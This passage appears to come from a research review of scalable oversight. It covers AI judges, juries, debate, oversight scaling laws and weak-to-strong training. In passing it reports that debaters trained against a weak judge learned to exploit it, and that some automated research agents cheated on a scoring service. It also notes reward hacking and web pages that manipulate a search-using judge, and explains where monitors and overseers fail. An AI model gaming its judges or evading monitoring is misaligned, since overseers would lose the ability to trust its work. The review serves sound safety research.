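| VerifiAgent | Chooses a tool for each check | 68.9% | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Think-RM | Reasons only | 86.0% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| RM-R1 | Reasons only | 80.1% | 72.4% | 67.7% |

Of the judges with checks, only TIR-Judge clearly beat the reasoning judges on RM-Bench. On the benchmark's code portion, where running a program should help most, it scored 69%, compared with about 56% for the two reasoning judges in the table. But on JudgeBench, TIR-Judge scored one point below RM-R1, and the other two judges with checks did much worse.

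These judges differ in training as well as tools, so the table does not isolate the effect of the tools. The benchmarks also understate what tools could add, because they consist of stored answers to questions that a judge can often settle by reading. If an agent says it has cancelled a booking, a judge has to guess whether that is true unless it can check the booking system. You et al. call for benchmarks that measure whether gathering evidence makes verdicts more reliable.

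Using a tool well takes skill. A judge may check the wrong claim, find a poor source or misread a result, and its verdict may then look better supported than it is. Search adds a security risk because a web page can contain instructions written to manipulate the judge.

### Juries

A developer can also ask several judges and take a majority vote. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 84% with five.

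Adding votes barely improves accuracy when all the judges get the same questions wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) models this by giving each question its own chance of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution. When errors are highly correlated, that chance is usually close to 0 or 1, so another vote nearly always repeats the first. If single votes are 70% accurate on average and the error correlation is 0.7, the model predicts that a majority vote will be 70.4% accurate with three votes and 70.6% with five.

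When single judges voted repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to be misleading, the correlation between their errors was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independent errors were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for predictions that allowed for correlation.

A majority vote among poor judges can be less accurate than a single judge. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar pairs, and five independent judges with that accuracy would produce a correct majority 43% of the time. In practice, the model's votes were so similar that accuracy barely changed, reaching 47.5% with three votes and 48.2% with five.

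Yang and colleagues' mixed juries also performed worse than they would have if their jurors' errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper judge called a decision model. On the HealthBench cases that the decision model got wrong, three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, about twice the 28% expected from independent errors. Adding the decision model as a fourth juror never helped significantly.

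A jury may be more useful for changing the type of error than for reducing the number of errors. In Grayzel's study, the majority vote of the three cheap judges agreed with human graders on 86.3% of the 1,000 proofs, slightly below DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone. Requiring all three to pass a proof gave 87.9% agreement, within the margin of error.

Judging by the precision and recall figures, the majority vote accepted 91% of good proofs and rejected 84% of bad ones, while the unanimous rule accepted 78% and rejected 93%. A developer choosing training examples might prefer the unanimous rule because it accepts fewer bad proofs.

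### Debate and written critiques

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems stronger than the judge. They hoped that a judge who could not find a flaw alone could recognise it once an opponent pointed it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

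In the best-known early results, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews two studies from 2024. In one, Khan and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions and showed the passage to the debaters but not to the judge. Debate beat consultancy, probably in part because the debaters quoted evidence the judge was missing. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage.

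Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, where the judge saw the whole problem but was a weaker model. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller, and it did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question directly. This setting is closer to the problem of supervising a stronger AI, whose work may be fully visible but too difficult for the judge to assess.

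Elasky and colleagues studied the same setting with newer models. A strong model wrote a solution, the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The last column shows the gain over consultancy in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying correct and wrong solutions.

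| Task | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

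In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. The critic could give the judge something to check, such as an input on which the program fails. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but was still clear.

Debate did not help when the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In those two pairings, the judges also checked solutions much less often when a critic was present, and tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. The comparison also somewhat favours debate, because a judge that hears only from the model that wrote the solution is more likely to accept it.

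Most of the benefit came from a single critique. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a developer can use the shorter sequence of answer, critique and verdict. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

All of this depends on the critic trying to be accurate. The critic in the experiment could agree with the solution, and nobody had trained it to persuade the judge. A critic that shares the policy's mistakes will miss them, and one that favors the policy could leave them unreported.

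People may gain more from debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, then chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of people in the consultancy test went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

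The human result is less certain than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a debate group of 92 people. A group that size would give the final figure a margin of error of about ten points, so the group may have done no better than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. When people answered a related question instead of the one under debate, the improvement was not statistically significant.

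Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's gain only just reached statistical significance, and the study included over 40 LLM experiments, so a few such results would be expected by chance. Both models also started with much higher accuracy than the human participants, so they had less room to improve.

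Discussing a case can lead judges to abandon correct answers. In panels of copies of one model, minorities with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than minorities with the wrong answer did. The reverse was true in panels of different models. Neither discussion nor voting significantly improved the AI groups' accuracy, whereas a weighted vote raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%.

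A weak judge can also appear to improve by adopting a stronger one's verdict. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B debate the much stronger GLM-5.1, and accuracy on LLMBar rose by 24 points to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate did not improve on the stronger judge. The researchers also did not record how often their software failed to read a verdict and filled one in, so they do not attribute the rise to the discussion.

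Training on debates is a harder test because debaters can learn what persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker judge, which improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback.

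## How oversight is expected to fail as the capability gap grows

Most experiments with weak judges test only a few pairs of models, so they can't show what happens as the capability gap grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so there is no evidence from practice yet either. Predictions therefore rest on contests between models of different strength and on experiments that train strong models with weak models' labels.

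### Separate ratings for overseer and overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game that either the overseer or the overseen model wins. In each game, every model gets two Elo ratings, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and only the difference between two ratings matters:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((overseen model's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

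Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins about 9%.

The researchers then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating from human votes on Chatbot Arena. They expected the game rating to stay flat while models were too weak to play the game at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again once models played perfectly.

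To test this, they had models write programs for a game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16. Ratings roughly followed the predicted curve and levelled off once models found this strategy.

The main study used four games: Mafia (a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden enemy), debate, finding a flaw planted in a program, and a role-played simulation of an AI company monitoring its own system. The last column gives the overseer's estimated chance of success when the model it oversees is 400 Arena points ahead.

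| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Overseen model's rating as ability rises | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Planted code flaws | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Simulated company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that guesses is right half the time, while a player acting at random in the other games almost never wins.

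### Why the slopes matter

The slopes determine whether oversight gets easier or harder as both models improve. The simulated company has favourable slopes, but its success rate is currently the lowest because its overseers start far behind.

Suppose both ratings rise in straight lines. Let L be the overseer's lead when the two models have equal general ability today, and let D be the gap in general ability between them. Once both models have gained x points of general ability, the overseer's lead is

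lead = L + (overseer's slope − overseen model's slope) × x − overseen model's slope × D

The middle term grows without limit until one of the models plateaus, so it eventually outweighs L. The table shows two invented games with a constant gap of 200 points.

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's lead at equal ability today | 200 | −100 |
| Overseer's slope | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Overseen model's slope | 1.0 | 0.5 |
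| Success today | 50% | 24% |
| Success after both gain 400 points | 24% | 50% |
| Success after both gain 800 points | 9% | 76% |

A developer who tested both methods today would choose A, although B is the better choice for later models.

The slopes for planted code flaws are as worrying as those of game A, but the reason for them may not apply to other tasks. Stronger models mainly got better at producing a program that met the game's requirements. When a program met them, overseers were no worse at recognising a stronger model's flaw than a weaker model's. In mathematics, by contrast, judges missed more honest mistakes by stronger policies.

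### Overseeing in several steps

The success rates at a gap of 400 already assume that the developer uses the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Take a game in which both slopes are 1, the overseer leads by 400 points at equal ability, and the final model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 33% of the time. Eight steps lower the chain's success rate to 27% because there are more opportunities to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best if the overseer has no lead at equal ability.

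Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the result of one step doesn't affect the next. If faults too small to count as a failure at any one step accumulate along the chain, the true chance of success is lower than the product.

Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. With a 1% chance of failure each time, at least one failure becomes more likely than not by the 69th round.

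### What a chat rating measures

The percentages depend on Arena ratings as a measure of intelligence, which is a weak point. A 400-point lead means that voters would prefer one model's answers to the other's about ten to one. Voters may prefer those answers for their style, and the rating does not measure how much harder the higher-rated model's work is to check.

Arena ratings could stop rising when voters can no longer tell which of two answers is better. Two models might then have similar ratings even if one could prove theorems that the other couldn't follow. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are imperfect and may reflect human preferences instead of intelligence, particularly among weaker models.

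The estimates for a gap of 400 points also assume that the straight lines continue beyond the data. The 14 models ranged from 1103 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, to 1377 for an early-2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, so the widest gap was 274 points.

Some of the slopes are based on little evidence. Each of the four debate datasets had only 20 questions, and on one of them, judges with greater general ability did hardly any better. In the simulated company, Gemini 2.0 Flash decided who had won, so those results depend on another learned judge.

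The success rates are therefore poor forecasts for 2026 models. The method is more useful, because a developer could measure both slopes on a real oversight task and replace the chat rating with success on problems with known answers.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

A weak overseer may not need to catch every error if the strong model already knows what the overseer is trying to teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a strong model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. The main measure was

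gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered half of the 30-point gap.

On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels, and larger students recovered more. In chess puzzles, the recovered share ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when the two models were close in size, and it fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, strong models usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result is the most relevant here because a reward model is itself a learned judge.

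Strong student models partly ignored their supervisors' mistakes, and larger students copied fewer of them. But when a student was much more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell before training had gone through the data once. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about five more percentage points of the performance gap between them, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

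Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For the widest gap in the language tasks, this raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method helps if the student is right when it disagrees with its supervisor, but it could strengthen the student's errors if the student is confidently wrong.

Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the last, also improved results in chess, but it helped only slightly in language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

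The experiment may understate how hard it will be to supervise models that exceed human ability. Its strong models had already been trained on a great deal of human-level work, but there are no written examples of superhuman work for future models to learn from. Future models may also be better at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the supervisor's mistakes, which would make them more likely to learn to imitate the supervisor instead of doing the task correctly.

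### Later results

Later work has raised scores in small experiments but has not shown that the methods transfer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on what the strong model can learn and traces them mainly to the quality of the weak model and the training objective. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image models on pictures unlike those the weak supervisor had trained on, and the strong model ended up worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of image corruption. Overseers of a new policy may face a similar shift.

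The largest gain came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two researchers had recovered 23% of the gap after spending seven days tuning earlier methods. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

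Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but lowered performance in code. One of the agents' methods had recovered 78% of the gap in the small models, but when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that their way of reading Sonnet's own preferences was too crude.

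The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that scored them against the correct answers. So although the weak model supplied the training labels, correct labels guided the choice of method. A developer supervising a model on problems that nobody can grade would have no such service.

### Where failure might come first

One view is that oversight will fail first on the hardest problems, because an overseer eventually can't follow the work. The chess results fit this view, since students recovered less of the gap as they moved further ahead of their supervisors. But Zhou and colleagues found that difficulty by itself mostly made judges reject correct answers, which usually does less damage than accepting wrong ones.

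Errors on hard problems may also be less consistent, which makes them easier to notice. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates models' errors into bias, the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes.

Two models can each be right 70% of the time on four-option questions but make different kinds of errors. On every question, the first picks the right option in 70% of attempts and each wrong option in 10%. The second gets the same 70% of questions right on every attempt, and on each of the others it repeats the same wrong answer. Measured by squared error, variance makes up 80% of the first model's error and none of the second's. Asking each model many times and taking its most common answer would fix nearly all of the first model's mistakes but none of the second's.

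Hägele and colleagues sampled answers from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. They conclude that failures of highly capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

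A different expectation is that oversight will fail first where no programmatic check exists, because nobody can see that a judge is wrong. Anthropic similarly distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have a measurable outcome, from "fuzzy" ones, and suggests that evaluation, rather than a shortage of ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. Even with a measurable outcome, some of the agents cheated by finding ways to score well without using the weak model's labels. The researchers detected and disqualified those entries, but this is much harder to do when there is no correct answer to compare with.

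Methods that use no correct labels could in principle make up for a judge's weakness by drawing on what the strong model has already learned. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. But when the researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that preference.

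A model may also pick up a different concept from the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the model was prompted about accuracy. The study also mixed mathematics with political value judgements. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the values, but no method did this reliably.

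Oversight is expected to fail first where errors are rare and coherent, meaning that the policy repeats the same mistake. Rare errors give a judge few examples to learn from and hardly affect its agreement rate. Coherent errors persist across repeated samples. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by training detectors on computer commands of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. They also varied the share of correct solutions in a set of mathematics problems. Methods that did well on balanced data became unreliable, and combining several predictors helped only partly.

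On this view, a task that the policy nearly always gets right can be riskier than a very hard one. The Qwen3 results partly support this, because errors on easy questions became rarer and more consistent as the models grew. Training against a flawed judge can also make errors consistent.

These expectations can all be right about different tasks. A research report can be hard to write, impossible to check with a program and mostly accurate, but still contain one false claim that the policy makes every time.

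### Whether judges keep pace

Developers usually build judges from the same kinds of models as policies, so better policies should come with better judges. *Mind the Gap* (2024) partly supports this. Very small models gained nothing from checking their own answers, but medium and large models improved when they reasoned before giving a verdict. With some checking methods, the relative generation-verification gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. In debate, judges' ratings also rose with general ability, while debaters' ratings did not.

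A judge built from the policy may make the same errors as the policy, so it can improve on average and still miss the errors that matter. Suppose a copy of the policy judges each answer by solving the problem again and rejecting the answer if it differs from its own. In the 70% example, a copy of the inconsistent model would repeat a given wrong answer only 10% of the time, so it would reject 90% of wrong answers. A copy of the consistent model would repeat every wrong answer and reject none. A copy that reads the reasoning might do better, but it could also accept the same faulty step.

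Using another company's model as the judge may not prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture shared more errors, which is a reason to use an outside judge. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges from different providers shared nearly as many errors as judges from the same provider. The first study compared answers to multiple-choice questions and the second compared verdicts on pairs of outputs, so different companies' models may differ more in what they know than in how they judge. Using a stronger judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the shared errors persisted when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier model.

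The advantage of checking answers over producing them may also shrink during training. Davidson and colleagues review a proposed "sharpening" effect, in which a model that repeatedly learns from its own verdicts becomes as good at producing answers as it is at checking them, and then has little left to learn from itself. They also cite cases in which models were already better at producing than at checking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let overseers monitor frontier models are weakening.

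Judging a policy may require an equally capable model, but developers would still need some way to know that this judge is reliable. They couldn't simply check it with a third model that has the same blind spots.

A weaker supervisor that knows different things from the model it supervises may be more useful than a stronger one that knows the same things. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weak models' labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, and the strong model gained more on tasks where the two differed more. They estimate that strong models could gain more from weak supervision than earlier work suggested if training made good use of what only the weak model knows. But models' mistakes become more alike as they improve, so capable judges that make different mistakes may become harder to find.
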